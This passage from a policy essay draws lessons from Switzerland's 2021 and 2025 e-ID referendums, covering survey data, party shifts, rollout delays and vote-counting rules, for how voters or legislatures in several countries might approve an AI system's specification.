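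Switzerland surveys about 3,000 eligible voters after every federal vote. In gfs.bern's *VOX-Analyse März 2021* (2021), 31% of those who voted No on the e-ID law gave data security or privacy as their first reason, and 30% said issuing an e-ID was a job for the state. A quarter gave no reason. Among all voters, 68% agreed that the authorities should issue the e-ID, including 54% of those who had voted Yes. That answer was especially useful because it identified a change both sides could accept.

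After the No vote, people kept their existing passwords and logins, which Swiss law did not regulate, according to the Swiss federal government's *Federal Act on Electronic Identification Services (e-ID Act)*. This was inconvenient but not urgent, so politicians had time to start again. Three days after the vote, members of every parliamentary group filed matching motions for a state e-ID (CDBF, 2021). The government then consulted the law's critics. One of them, Erik Schönenberger of the Digital Society association, says in Swissinfo's *How digital civil society helped shape the Swiss e-ID* (2025), "On Sunday we were still fighting each other – from Monday we sat together."

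Under Switzerland's new e-ID law, the state would issue the e-ID, and users would share only the information needed for each purpose. Someone buying wine online could prove they are old enough without revealing their date of birth. The law passed on 28 September 2025 with 50.39% of the vote, on a turnout of 49.55%, according to the federal government's *e-ID law approved at the ballot box* (2025).

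The margin was narrow even though the revision had apparently dealt with the main objection. The survey after the second vote, gfs.bern's *Zusammenfassung der VOX-Analyse September 2025* (2025), shows that the new law gained many supporters on the left but lost some on the right.

| Supporters of | Yes in 2021 | Yes in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Greens | 14% | 67% |
| Social Democrats | 18% | 69% |
| Green Liberals | 43% | 79% |
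| FDP (liberal right) | 50% | 62% |
| Swiss People's Party | 46% | 24% |

Many people who had distrusted private companies probably trusted the state, while others trusted it less. But the parties had also changed sides. The Greens and Social Democrats had opposed the 2021 law, and the People's Party had supported it. In 2025 the People's Party was the only major party calling for a No. As in Colombia, it is hard to separate the effect of new terms from the effect of party cues. Swissinfo's *Five lessons from Swiss voters’ acceptance of e-ID* also argues that a property-tax question on the same ballot brought out conservative homeowners, most of whom rejected the e-ID.

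The drafters therefore benefited from a clear reason for the first No, but they could not tell from it who would object to the new version. By 2025 opponents were mostly worried about surveillance, data protection and people who struggle with digital tools. There was a hint of wider opposition in the 2021 survey, where half of No voters disagreed that the e-ID was the right step and would make life simpler, although some may have been thinking only of the private version.

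Other defeats are harder to interpret. The political scientist Marc Bühlmann told Swissinfo that interpreting a No vote is itself a political decision. Voters narrowly rejected a carbon emissions law in 2021. Its replacement never went to a vote, and Bühlmann doubts that the Greens would consider it much of an improvement.

### What the Swiss Yes left open

Approval did not settle when the e-ID would arrive or exactly what it would do. In December 2025 the Swiss Federal Audit Office (2025) found that the design for encrypting user data was unfinished. Biometric Update's *Why Switzerland postponed the rollout of its digital ID* links that audit to a delay until December 2026. To save money, the federal government also dropped several planned features, including a back-up service and a connection to foreign e-ID systems.

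In June 2026 the government postponed the launch again, this time without setting a new date. The Swiss federal government's *New Timeline for the Introduction of the e-ID and the Trust Infrastructure* (2026) explains that the system needed stronger protection against malware and deepfakes because of recent advances in AI. Because the vote was so close, officials had also promised to address opponents' main criticisms before launch. These delays seem sensible, but they show how soon a technical system can need changes that voters did not consider.

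The government also promised during the campaign that the e-ID would be optional, but Swissinfo notes that the word does not appear in the law. La Télé's *Les opposants à l’e-ID lancent une initiative pour encadrer le numérique* (2026) reports that opponents began collecting signatures in November 2026 for a constitutional amendment that would guarantee access to services without an e-ID. One of the initiative's leaders said he trusted the present government but wanted the promise to last for decades. Drafters of an AI specification could avoid some of this trouble by listing the main promises made in the campaign for its approval and showing which clause, if any, secures each one.

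### A system used in many countries

The rules for counting votes mattered in Switzerland's 2025 e-ID referendum, even though the country already had an electorate. Swiss citizens abroad voted 63.93% Yes, and without them the Yes share would have been only 50.14% (Rutz, *Switzerland to introduce e-ID*, 2025). Only 7.5 of 23 cantons were in favour, counting each of the six half-cantons as a half (Le News, *Swiss voters back digital IDs and homeowner tax reform*, 2025). The law still passed because it was an ordinary statute, which needs only a majority of voters. A constitutional amendment would have failed with the same votes because it also needs a majority of cantons.

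For an AI system used in many countries, officials could count all the votes together, but one very large country could then impose the specification on the others.

Each country could instead decide only for itself. That would work for a power grid, or for a chatbot that can follow different rules in different places, but not for DNA screening, because the most lenient country would weaken everyone's protection.

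Concurrent majorities would protect small countries but make approval much less likely. If each of ten countries has an independent 80% chance of voting Yes, the chance that all ten do is only about 11%. If seven Yes votes are enough, the chance rises to 88%, but then up to three countries may have to live with a specification they rejected. Real votes would not be independent, since a scandal could turn several electorates against the system at once.

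Countries would also have to approve the same text. If the ninth country amended it, the first eight might need to vote again, so it would be better to hold the votes on the same day or to allow no amendments after the first vote.

Legislatures could approve later changes more easily than voters could. But a legislature can give only as much democratic authority as it has, and people in a country without free elections would have no real say under any of these arrangements.

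For a system whose failures can cross borders, the most workable choice is probably a treaty, ratified by legislatures, that sets a minimum standard. Countries could hold popular votes on stricter limits, as long as these did not weaken protection elsewhere. The minimum might be low, since every participating government would have to accept it. A company could base itself in a country that stayed out, so the countries that joined would need to refuse any of its products that did not meet the standard.
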